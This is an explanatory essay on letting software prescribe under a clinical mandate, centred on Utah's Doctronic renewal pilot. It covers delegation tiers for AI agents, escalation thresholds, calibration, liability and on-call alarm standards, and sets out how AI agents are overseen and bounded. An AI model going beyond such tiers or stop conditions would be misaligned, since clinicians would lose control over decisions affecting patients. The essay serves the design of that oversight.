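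Eric Thomas and colleagues published the best-known study of this arrangement in JAMA in 2009. It covered six units in five hospitals, with 2,034 patients before the remote service began and 2,108 after. *The effect of telemedicine in critically ill patients* (Wilcox and Adhikari, 2012) describes how the service ran. Two remote physicians worked from noon to 7 a.m. on weekdays and around the clock at weekends, and checked the sickest patients every hour. Local doctors gave them full authority over treatment for only 31 per cent of patients. For nearly all the rest, the remote team could step in only when the patient's life was in danger.

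Hospital deaths fell from 12.0 per cent to 9.9 per cent, but Medical Xpress (2009) reports that the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. A later study at the University of Massachusetts had better results. Thomas told IEEE Spectrum's *Patients in ICUs Do Better With Telemedicine* that this was probably because the remote doctors there had the authority to treat every patient at any time. His explanation is plausible but unproven, because the Massachusetts team also checked in real time whether the wards were following best practice, and none of the 11 studies that Wilcox and Adhikari found was randomised. Anyone evaluating a clinical system should therefore record how much authority it had over each patient. Otherwise, a disappointing result could mean either that the system was ineffective or that it was not allowed to act.

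Doctors' willingness to delegate varied widely. In a study of two community hospitals, also covered by Wilcox and Adhikari, doctors could choose among four levels. At the teaching hospital, 25 per cent granted unrestricted authority in the first period and 57 per cent in the second. At the other hospital, the figures were 9 and 27 per cent. This suggests that familiarity builds trust, although it doesn't show that the trust was deserved. In a third study, of 2,607 doctors at five hospitals, 97 per cent chose the middle of three levels, which let the remote team adjust care to match best practice. That looks more like doctors accepting a default than making individual judgements, so whoever designs the form may in effect be setting the mandate.

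### What these arrangements take for granted

All these arrangements delegate to someone with a licence, which a board can take away. The nurse or remote doctor also has years of training that the document doesn't cover. A protocol can tell her to proceed "if the patient is stable" because she knows what that means. If a patient meets every criterion but looks grey and frightened, she will stop anyway. Software proceeds when the criteria are met, unless someone has foreseen the exception. In remote intensive care, a bedside nurse can also question a strange order before she carries it out. A man renewing his tablets at home has nobody to do this until his request reaches the pharmacist.

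A nurse who misreads a protocol can harm the patients on her shift until a colleague notices, but a software fault can affect every patient with the same feature on the same night. Safe behaviour before an update also doesn't show that the software will behave safely afterwards. A mandate for software therefore needs two clauses that a standing order doesn't: one that suspends the system's authority after an update, as in the specimen, and one that caps how many times it may act before a human checks a sample of its actions.

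### Specifying authority in tiers

Software engineers have begun to write such documents for AI agents. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) argues that teams now put decisions about an agent's authority in prompts and configuration files, where nobody outside the team can review them. It proposes two documents.

The team must first justify using an agent at all and commit beforehand to a measurable gain over something simpler. The delegation policy then sorts the agent's possible actions into three tiers: autonomous, advisory and prohibited. The agent may take autonomous actions without human review. It may propose advisory actions, but a human must approve them. It may never take prohibited actions, whatever anyone instructs. The policy also sets *stop conditions*, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, because an agent without them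 may keep trying.

Their main example is a group of agents that prepares patients to leave hospital. One agent reconciles medication lists, a second deals with insurers and appointments, and a third drafts the patient's instructions, while a fourth program coordinates them. The policy would work like this:

- The agents may read the chart, compare medication lists and look up appointments on their own.
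- They may flag a discrepancy between lists and draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve the result.
- They may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order.
- They must stop if information has been missing from the chart for two hours, if a system is down or if a clinician overrides them.
- If two agents disagree and cannot resolve it after a set number of attempts, the coordinator escalates to a clinician. If a time limit passes, it transfers the case to the clinician on call.

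The team would have to show a fall of at least 20 per cent in discharge delays and medication errors over 90 patients. Before any change of model, it would also have to retest every boundary between tiers and get clinical sign-off. Arora and colleagues developed this worked illustration with advice from two experienced practitioners. Nobody has yet tested whether hospitals that write such policies have fewer accidents.

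The tiers need adapting for a system on autopilot. In the hospital example, the autonomous tier contains only reading and comparing, so the agents never do anything to a patient without approval. A renewal service has to put a consequential act, renewing a prescription, in that tier, and whether it belongs there depends on the case. Renewing apixaban might be autonomous when the kidney test is recent, advisory when it is old and prohibited when two records show different doses. The policy should therefore assign a tier to each combination of act and circumstances. It should also cover what happens when the on-call clinician doesn't answer, which the discharge example leaves out.

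### Two trials of prescribing under a mandate

An early test of delegated prescribing used a smart speaker. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, recruited 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. The patients came from four Stanford clinics between 2021 and 2022. Finding the right dose takes frequent small changes, but patients typically have their dose changed only at clinic visits three to six months apart.

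Half the patients received a speaker running a program built on Amazon's Alexa. Each patient's clinician chose a protocol through a website, setting the starting insulin dose, the target range for morning blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. Patients then spoke to the device for about two minutes a day, reporting their blood sugar and the insulin they had taken, and it told them what to take next. The other half received usual care and a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

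| Result after eight weeks | Voice program (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Patients who reached their blood-sugar target | 13 | 4 |
| Insulin taken as directed | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Episodes of severe low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

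The program handled all 11 mild episodes itself by lowering the dose. The benefit is large for so small a trial, but the evidence on safety is limited. Even with no severe episodes among 16 people, the true risk of one over eight weeks could be as high as about one in six. The two counts of mild episodes are also hard to compare because they depend on what patients logged.

The trial is still a good model of a mandate. A clinician who knew the patient set the limits for each case and later changed them in four of the 16. The program followed fixed rules based on specialist guidelines, and Nayak and colleagues stress that the AI handled the conversation and did not decide the dose on its own. Designers using a language model today can keep that division by letting the model talk to the patient while ordinary code enforces the limits.

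A more recent trial went further and let a learned model decide who should receive a drug to prevent acute graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from a transplant donor attack the recipient's body. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences had built a model called daGOAT to forecast the severe form, which developed within 100 days in 16 per cent of adults and 24 per cent of children in the patient records they used. In the trial, published in Nature Communications in 2025, the AI tracked more than 140 changing clinical measurements in patients with half-matched donors and prescribed the drug to those it classified as high risk. *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* reports that physicians and patients were free to modify or decline the prescription, and that most let the AI prescribe.

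Their acceptance shows that doctors will let a model prescribe in a dangerous illness when they can overrule it, but not that the prescriptions were right. The model's area under the curve was about 0.78 in its earlier test, so it will recommend the drug for some patients who would never have needed it and miss others who would. A veto is a sensible safeguard against these errors on a transplant ward, which is staffed day and night, but the same mandate would be much riskier for a patient at home.

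### What Utah waived

In both trials, the patients had their own doctors and the law needed no adjustment. Utah had to set some law aside, because its statutes assume that whoever authorises a prescription holds a licence. Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division won't enforce three groups of rules while the company keeps to its terms:

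- It won't treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice.
- It won't discipline clinicians who only lend their names to renewals and have no direct contact with the patient.
- It relaxes several duties in the state's telehealth law. The software meets the duty to take a history by following its own questionnaire. It meets the duty to know what medical help is available near the patient, so as to refer him, by following its escalation protocol. It doesn't have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

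The telehealth concessions matter most when the software calls a physician and she doesn't answer. A human telehealth doctor should know where the nearest emergency department is, but the software only has to make the call, and the law no longer requires anyone to know where else the patient could go. The missing record makes this worse, because whoever sees the patient next may have nothing to read. Doctronic has promised to log every decision the software makes, but a log that the company and the state can inspect doesn't help an emergency doctor treating the patient on a Sunday morning.

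The waiver covers only enforcement by the state. An injured patient can still sue, and Holland & Knight notes that the agreements for the three newer pilots neither shield the companies from liability nor change the professional standard of care. Doctronic must also cover the state's losses if its pilot leads to a claim.

### The state's objection to Doctronic's disclaimers

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, however, found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service for patients stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, disclaimed responsibility for harm from delayed care and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

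An American malpractice claim normally depends on a doctor-patient relationship, which Doctronic denied. The disclaimer about delay would have applied to the patient whose escalation nobody answered. The office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. In May 2026 it proposed that the company delete the malpractice clause, stop denying the relationship for renewals and drop the cap for claims about renewals.

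The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's current public answers say that its contracts ban broad disclaimers and require companies either to insure themselves against harm from AI or to buy malpractice cover for it. The agreement that Doctronic signed in October 2025 contains neither term, and the office's list of later changes to that contract doesn't mention them, although it does record the removal of the drugs flecainide and butalbital from the drug list. Patients should be able to see in the contract itself that the company is insured. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* warns that the law on liability for AI's clinical decisions remains unsettled, and suggests that the pilot's malpractice cover may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility.

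### Federal and European law

Utah can't waive federal law. Since 2016, Congress has exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, on several conditions. One is that the software advises a health professional, who can independently review the basis for its advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The January 2026 revision of the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but it keeps that condition. A company whose physicians check every renewal can at least argue that its software qualifies for the exemption. It can no longer argue this once renewals take effect without a professional first reviewing the software's advice.

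Federal law also requires prescriptions to come from a licensed practitioner, which helps explain why a physician's name appears on every Utah renewal. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), which would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved, cleared or authorised it. Congress has not passed the bill, which is only a few lines long and doesn't address who would be liable.

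Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

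Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it leaves room for autopilot mode. It is much harder to reconcile with having nobody on duty, since a stop button is useless if no one is there to press it. Hospitals have time to prepare because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

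### Who should answer for harm

The case for holding the developer liable is that only the developer can fix the software. It also sees errors from all its customers, can insure against them, and will test more carefully if it has to pay for what it misses. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and should accept it. Developers can reply that they don't control how a hospital uses the product. If a company sold its software for use with a physician on call, it shouldn't have to pay for harm caused by the hospital's failure to schedule one.

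The main reason to hold the institution responsible is that it chooses the hours, the patients and the staffing, and can switch the system off. But a small clinic can't inspect a model's inner workings. If it has to pay for defects it couldn't have found, it may decide not to offer the service, which would also harm patients in places with few doctors.

Traditionally, the clinician answers for errors, since she has a licence, insurance and a duty that courts understand. Holding her liable makes sense when she has examined the case. If she was responsible in name only, liability gives the patient someone to sue but doesn't prevent errors, because she had no chance to catch them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a machine she barely controlled. Utah shields the clinician from state discipline but not from lawsuits,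 even though she may never have seen the request.

The fairest rule is to make each party liable for what it controlled. Suppose a patient on apixaban bleeds. If the software misread the label on his bottle, the developer should pay. If the software followed the mandate exactly but the mandate accepted a kidney test that was too old, the institution that signed it should pay. If a physician acknowledged the case and chose the wrong dose, she is responsible. Doctronic builds the software, runs the service and engages the physicians, so its patients have little need to work out which role was at fault. A patient whose hospital buys its software from another company may have to sue both while they blame each other, unless their contract already says which of them pays him first.

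If the patient has a stroke because nobody answered the call, the institution should compensate him, since it promised him a physician. But he may struggle to prove that anyone was late if the mandate, like Utah's, sets no deadline for the physician's reply.

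## Setting the rule for when a case goes to a clinician

The specimen mandate for apixaban requires the software to call a physician if an item is missing, conflicts with another or shows a warning sign. Someone had to foresee each of those conditions, so the service also needs a rule for cases that meet none of them but that the software may still be getting wrong.

### Fixed rules and estimated uncertainty

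A *fixed rule* sends a case to a clinician whenever a named condition holds. The condition might be a missing kidney test, a symptom such as black stools, or a new drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. According to Holland & Knight, the software in Utah's August AI pilot screens refill requests for drug interactions and gaps in medication.

The other kind of trigger is *estimated uncertainty*. The software estimates the probability that its decision is wrong and escalates the case if that probability is above a threshold. Doctronic appears to use both kinds. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that Doctronic's software checks for contraindications (reasons not to give a patient a drug) and escalates uncertain cases. The article doesn't give the threshold, which largely determines how many patients have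 to wait for a doctor.

Fixed rules are easy to read and test. A pharmacist can enter an invented patient with black stools and check whether the software alerts anyone. But a rule can't respond to information the software never receives. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) recounts that researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine raised this objection to the Utah pilot. They noted that public materials don't show whether Doctronic's software has access to laboratory results, and wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The specimen mandate partly solves this by treating a missing kidney test as a trigger, but that works only for data someone knew to ask for. It doesn't help if a patient has started taking ibuprofen and forgets to mention it.

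Each added rule can also send more requests to a physician unnecessarily. Suppose a service has 20 rules, and each one needlessly catches 2 requests in 100. If the rules fire independently, about a third of all requests will go to a physician when they don't need to.

An uncertainty estimate can pick up a case that no rule describes, such as a patient whose answers are each acceptable but make an odd combination. However, it tends to be least reliable for unusual patients, where the service needs it most. A sound design therefore runs the fixed rules first and lets the estimate add escalations but never cancel one. The man with two apixaban doses on record goes to the physician even if the software estimates a 99 per cent chance that the higher dose is right.

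### When a stated probability means what it says

The confidence threshold for the biopsy program COBIx works only if the program is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match its accuracy. To check calibration, a team groups past cases by predicted probability and counts the errors in each group.

A model's risk estimates have to separate risky cases from safe ones as well as be calibrated. In Utah, 9 per cent of proposed renewals needed a second look. A program that gave every renewal a 9 per cent chance of needing one would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used it to decide which patients to call a physician about.

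Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration in a small group. Imagine 1,000 renewals, each with a stated 2 per cent risk of error, of which 20 turn out to be wrong. The stated risk matches the overall error rate, but if 100 of the patients have kidney disease and account for 15 of the errors, their true risk is 15 per cent. The team has to repeat the calibration check for each group of patients in which an error would be especially harmful.

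In a service built on a language model, the simplest way to estimate how reliable an answer is is to ask the model how confident it is. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,965 multiple-choice questions and 12 models. The weaker models tended to report more confidence. Qwen2-7B, a small model, answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly with an average stated confidence of 76 per cent, while GPT-4o answered 74 per cent correctly with an average of 63 per cent. GPT-4o separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model, but its stated confidence was only about five points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

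A team could correct the averages by replacing each stated figure with the error rate observed at that figure. This kind of correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because both receive nearly the same score.

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on medical questions, some of which had no correct option. The models often picked a wrong option with high confidence instead of reporting that none was correct. A renewal service faces much the same problem when the fact that would settle a case is missing.

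Companies have since replaced most of those models, and newer ones may do better. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) still describes language models as overconfident, but it cites a 2024 study for this. A service shouldn't assume that the old results still hold or that newer models have improved. To estimate how reliable an answer is, it can ask its own model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, or train a separate program on physicians' past reviews. Either way, it has to check these estimates against real cases from its own patients, and again after each update.

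### Working out the threshold

Once the estimates are reliable, the service can calculate when to escalate. Let *p* be the probability that the software's decision is wrong, *H* the average harm if it is wrong, and *C* the cost of a physician's review. If the software acts alone, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it escalates and the physician catches any error, the cost is *C*. It should therefore escalate when

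*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose a review costs $20 and a wrong renewal of cetirizine, a hay-fever tablet, does $100 of harm on average, mostly in drowsiness and wasted tablets. The threshold is 20 / 100, so the software should call a physician if the chance of error is above 1 in 5. For apixaban, a blood thinner, suppose that one wrong renewal in 50 leads to a stroke or a serious bleed, and that the service values the harm from each at $500,000. The average harm of a wrong renewal is then $10,000 and the threshold is 20 / 10,000, or 1 in 500. With these invented figures, the probability that a renewal is correct must be at least 80 per cent for cetirizine and 99.8 per cent for apixaban, so a single confidence threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

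Physicians miss errors too. If the reviewer catches only 80 per cent of them, review prevents less harm and the apixaban threshold rises to 1 in 400. When nobody is on duty, escalating also delays care, and the harm from that delay can make escalation the worse choice.

A service would struggle to show that its software meets a threshold of 1 in 500. It would need about 1,500 reviewed apixaban renewals in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below that. Utah planned to check 250 renewals in each class of drug. Even if all 250 were correct, that would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 80. For dangerous drugs, the service therefore has to rely mainly on fixed rules to decide which cases go to a clinician, because it can't collect enough cases to prove that the estimate is good enough.

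### When the physician can't review everything

The formula assumes that the service can buy another review whenever it wants one. A physician on call overnight has only so many hours. Suppose that 100 requests arrive in one night, none of which breaks a fixed rule:

| Requests | Chance of error | Average harm of an error | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for blood thinners | 2% | $10,000 | $200 |
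| 20 for blood-pressure drugs, with no recent reading | 5% | $1,000 | $50 |
| 10 for blood-pressure drugs, with a recent reading | 3% | $1,000 | $30 |
| 60 for hay-fever tablets | 10% | $100 | $10 |

At $20 a review, the first 40 requests are worth escalating. The software handles the 60 hay-fever requests, so the autonomous share is 60 per cent. If the physician has time for only 20 reviews, she should take all the blood thinners and 10 of the blood-pressure requests without a reading. This limit in effect raises the price of a review from $20 to $50, and the threshold for a blood-pressure drug from a 2 per cent chance of error to 5 per cent.

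If the service ranked cases by uncertainty alone, the hay-fever tablets would come first because they have the highest chance of error. Twenty reviews would then prevent $200 of expected harm instead of $2,500.

That leaves 20 blood-pressure requests that should be reviewed but can't be that night. If the software renewed them all, the expected harm would be $800, while reviewing them would cost $400, so the service should pay for more physician time. Until it does, these requests can usually wait until morning if the patients still have tablets. I would not let a busy night override a fixed rule, because the calculation applies only where the mandate allows the software to act, however long the queue is.

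### Learning from past cases when to defer

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for setting thresholds that doesn't require the model's scores to be calibrated. The team takes past cases with known answers and measures how poorly the model's scores fitted the truth. It then uses those measurements to set a cut-off, so that the software produces a set of plausible answers that includes the right one in, say, 95 per cent of new cases. If the set contains exactly one answer, the software may act on it. If it contains several or none, the case goes to a clinician.

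Olsson and colleagues (2022) applied the method to prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Their program made 14 errors about the presence of cancer in 794 predictions without the method, but only one when the method was used to flag unreliable predictions, of which there were 175. A pathologist would thus have had to read about 13 extra biopsies for each error avoided, which seems worthwhile when the error concerns cancer.

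The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble past ones, and it applies to the error rate across all cases, not the rate among those the software decides alone. If the software decides half the cases and the overall error rate is 5 per cent, all the errors could fall in its half, making 1 in 10 of its decisions wrong. A team should therefore measure errors separately among the cases that no clinician will see.

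*Learned deferral* also takes the clinician's mistakes into account. The team trains a program on cases with the software's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer, so that it learns when the clinician does better than the software. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) tested one such program, CoDoc, on past British breast screenings. Compared with the usual reading by two people, CoDoc produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms, missed no more cancers and cut the readers' work by 66 per cent. But such a program learns how well clinicians did under the conditions in its training data. If they were rested and working by day, it may defer too readily to a tired physician at 3 a.m.

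### What 136 American prescribers wanted

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 clinicians who prescribe drugs in the United States. Three-quarters were physicians, 22 per cent were nurse practitioners and the rest were physician assistants. Eighty-six per cent already used AI at work.

The survey first asked whether AI agents should prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5 per cent of respondents supported this for patients without complex conditions, and 14 per cent supported it for medically complex patients. Support was about 5 per cent or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, and more than 83 per cent opposed each.

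The survey then described a "calibrated confidence-based escalation mechanism", which halts the agent and sends the case to a clinician when confidence falls below a threshold. When asked how this affected their willingness to let AI agents prescribe, 67.4 per cent of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism. On a five-point safety scale, where 3 meant as safe as an agent with no escalation, respondents rated an agent with a calibrated mechanism safer, at an average of 3.71, and one with an uncalibrated mechanism less safe, at 2.06.

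The question had no option for clinicians who would refuse autonomous prescribing even with the mechanism, and the earlier answers suggest there were many, so the 67.4 per cent doesn't show support for autonomous prescribing with a safeguard. The survey's definition also described only the halt below a threshold, without explaining that "calibrated" means that confidence matches accuracy. The answers are therefore better evidence that prescribers want escalation than that they want statistical calibration.

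The prescribers didn't agree on who should set the threshold. While 59.5 per cent chose regulators, independent clinical boards or bodies representing several groups, only 5.3 per cent chose the AI company. The low support for companies matters in Utah, where Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

LaRocco and colleagues also asked what an escalated case should look like on the clinician's screen. In one scenario, the agent is unsure because several drugs are defensible and the evidence doesn't favour one. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more training data won't remove. In the other, the agent is unsure because its training data contained few patients like this one. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data could reduce. About 60 per cent of the prescribers said the two scenarios required fundamentally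 different approaches to the review.

| What the screen should show | Several defensible drugs | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with the agent's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues recommend hiding the agent's suggestion in the second scenario, because people tend to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. Slightly less than half of the prescribers surveyed agreed, which is only partial support. The apixaban case doesn't fit either scenario well. The uncertainty there comes from not knowing why the last doctor halved the dose, which somebody could find out. The most useful screen would show both records, state that there is no recent kidney test and let the physician order one.

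Finally, the prescribers read four stories in which an agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. They rated how responsible each of five parties was, from 0 to 5. In all four stories, they rated the organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) as more responsible than the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed. When the agent hadn't escalated, they held the AI company more responsible if the agent's confidence had been high than if it had been low. They always held the patient least responsible, although the survey stated that the patient had consented.

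LaRocco and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians accept more responsibility when the system shows them its uncertainty. That may be so, but in the stories where the agent reported its confidence, it also escalated the case and a clinician approved the prescription, and any of these could explain the shift. Clinicians also have a stake in who is held responsible, and liability was the overriding concern in their written comments.

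Most of the respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that strong opponents may have been more likely to reply. The survey also didn't test whether clinicians would still accept responsibility if they had less time than they wanted for a case, which is usual for a physician on call. The main limitation is that the survey measured opinions. Designers can learn from it what prescribers will accept, but they would need a trial to find out whether the mechanism prevents harm.

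They also claim that a system with all these safeguards resembles supervised decision support more than an autonomous agent. That depends on how many requests the software escalates. They are right if it escalates 90 per cent, but Doctronic's escalated 28 per cent, and at that rate most patients would never have a clinician look at their case once the software began to act alone.

### Utah's results as a two-by-two table

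In the five-month results that the state published in May 2026, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the software's proposed renewals and judged 69 per cent of its escalations appropriate. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| | Physician thought renewal was fine | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposed renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 (missed escalations) | 72 |
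| Software escalated | 8.7 (needless escalations) | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The software escalated about 19 of the roughly 26 cases that a physician thought needed a closer look, or three in four. Its decisions matched the physician's in 85 cases in 100. A program that proposed renewal for everyone would have matched in 74, so the 91 per cent figure alone overstates how well the software distinguished between cases.

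The state's office, quoted by TechTarget, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. That is right for some of the drugs on the list. Suppose a looser threshold would spare the physician five reviews, four of them needless and the fifth an escalation that would now be missed. At $20 a review, this saves $100. The change would be worth making for cetirizine if a missed escalation costs less than $100 on average, but almost certainly not for apixaban. If Doctronic tunes the system, it should set the threshold separately for each drug.

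The company has also publicised a higher figure, 97 per cent agreement with human doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare's account of the state's data sheet, this is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually saw no need for it. The rise from 91 to 97 per cent implies that the second physician agreed with the software in about six of the nine disputed cases in every 100 proposals.

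But this procedure could only raise the figure, because nobody reread the approved cases. If a second physician had reread them and objected to 5 per cent, both physicians would have approved only about 86 per cent of the proposals. The 97 per cent is still useful for setting the lower end of a range for missed escalations. They lie between about 2 per 100 requests, if both physicians have to object, and 6.5, if one objection is enough.

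The Department of Commerce cited an even higher figure before the pilot had results. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the department had said the AI matched doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that critics pointed out the lack of peer review. Doctronic gave regulators a similar figure, but it came from urgent-care cases, not renewals.

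Doctronic's own physicians judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it should have asked. Their ties to the company and their limited information suggest that the true number of missed escalations is higher than the table shows. In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. That standard would be fair if two physicians had independently reviewed a random sample of requests, but far too easy to meet if the comparison came from the disputed cases, where physicians disagreed most.

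The slides also rated the disagreements as generally mild. Doctronic had earlier given the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ratings that ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". More recent figures are less favourable. Nonalgorithmic summarises data that Doctronic gave the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published in October 2026. From January to September, the service received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter.

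That is far below the 72 per cent in the earlier results, but the 72 per cent may cover only requests that reached a clinical decision, while the 2,317 may include patients who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. The lower figure is the better starting point for planners estimating how many patients the service will help.

In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the software over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is more than 1 in 50. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures. In the worked example, an error rate of 1 in 50 would be acceptable for cetirizine and ten times too high for apixaban, but the published count combines all the drugs.

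## Finding out that nobody is answering, and reaching someone else

Even a good escalation rule can only send a case to a physician's phone. The service sent the case of the man with two apixaban doses on record at 11:40 on Saturday night, and nobody had replied by 12:10. It now has to work out whether the physician has taken the case and, if she hasn't, whom to try next. The service could have done part of this work before the man logged on.

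### From sent to acted on

A message to a physician can pass through five states, and software can check some of them much better than others.

| State | What has happened | How software can tell | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The service has passed the message to a network | Its own log | The network may have dropped it |
| Delivered | Her phone has received it | A receipt from the phone | The phone may be in a locker |
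| Read | Somebody has opened it | A read receipt | She may have opened it half asleep, or a colleague may have |
| Acknowledged | She has taken charge of the case | A reply made under her own login | An emergency may call her away |
| Acted on | She has decided the case | An order or note in a record the software can see | A decision given by telephone leaves no trace until she writes it down |

A service needs two timers because a physician may accept a case and then not act on it. The first timer runs until the physician accepts the case, and the second runs until a decision appears in the record. If the second timer expires, the software should call the same physician again before trying anyone else.

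*Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes a similar scheme for hospital nurses. Every alert is marked as acknowledged, assessed, escalated, resolved, or deferred with a reason, so that none is overlooked. The article also recommends counting the alerts that nobody closed and tracking overnight response. An overall average can hide poor response at night. If 90 per cent of calls come by day and physicians answer 98 per cent of those in time, the service can miss half its night calls and still report that it answers 93 per cent of all calls in time.

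Measuring reply times also requires reliable timestamps. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* describes a hospital app that recorded when a surgical patient deteriorated and when staff acknowledged it. Each nurse collected a smartphone at the start of the shift and logged in under her own name. A service could use this routine as an early warning, because a phone still on its charger ten minutes into the shift probably means that somebody hasn't arrived.

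### What the alarm standard requires

Makers of ventilators, infusion pumps and bedside monitors have dealt with absent staff for much longer than makers of prescribing software. Their international standard for alarms is IEC 60601-1-8, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the standard's second amendment, IEC (2020) distinguishes three kinds of system for telling distant staff about an alarm:

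- A *distributed information system* passes on news of an alarm but doesn't guarantee delivery. If a remote device in such a system can't raise an alarm when its connection fails, it must carry a warning that nobody should rely on it to receive alarms. The standard's example is a one-way pager.
- A *distributed alarm system* confirms delivery. Each part checks that the next part has received the alarm, and a failed connection sets off an alarm of its own.
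- A *distributed alarm system with operator confirmation* also lets the person who receives the alarm accept or reject responsibility for it.

If neither reply comes within a specified period, the third kind of system automatically records *responsibility undefined*, which means that the person isn't responding. The system can redirect an alarm to somebody else as soon as the person rejects it. Designers should also have it redirect the alarm when the period ends without a reply.

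The standard distinguishes between a person who doesn't respond and a connection that has failed. If the connection fails, the system must raise a technical alarm on all the relevant devices, and the manufacturer should provide a safe mode, such as a louder alarm at the bedside or a second communication route. The two problems need different remedies. If a physician is asleep, the service should call her deputy, but that won't help when the network is down and the call depends on it.

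In the standard, "acknowledged" means only that somebody has silenced the alarm's sound, either for a set time or until the problem goes away. A separate state, *responsibility accepted*, means that a human has taken charge. A supplier could truthfully advertise acknowledged alarms even if its software only lets users silence them, so buyers should check what the supplier means by the term.

The standard also requires a way for staff to withdraw their acceptance while the problem continues. A physician who accepted the apixaban case and is then called to a cardiac arrest could release the case with one tap, and the service would call the next person. Manufacturers must disclose the longest delay before a remote alarm sounds, or how long the system takes to detect that the alarm hasn't been delivered.

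The standard is weaker on record-keeping. It makes logs optional, and if a manufacturer provides one, it only recommends recording who accepted or rejected each alarm. A service that acts without a clinician should make those entries compulsory, because otherwise it can't work out how long anyone took to reply.

Utah's escalation protocol lacks a deadline. The design in IEC 60601-1-8 would supply one, even though that standard applies to medical electrical equipment, which generally doesn't include prescription websites.

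### Noticing an absence before a patient needs someone

A service can check whether staff are reachable even when it has no case for them. The usual method is a regular check-in signal, which engineers call a heartbeat. For example, the on-call phone sends the server a short message every ten minutes, and the server treats the phone as unreachable after a set number of missed messages.

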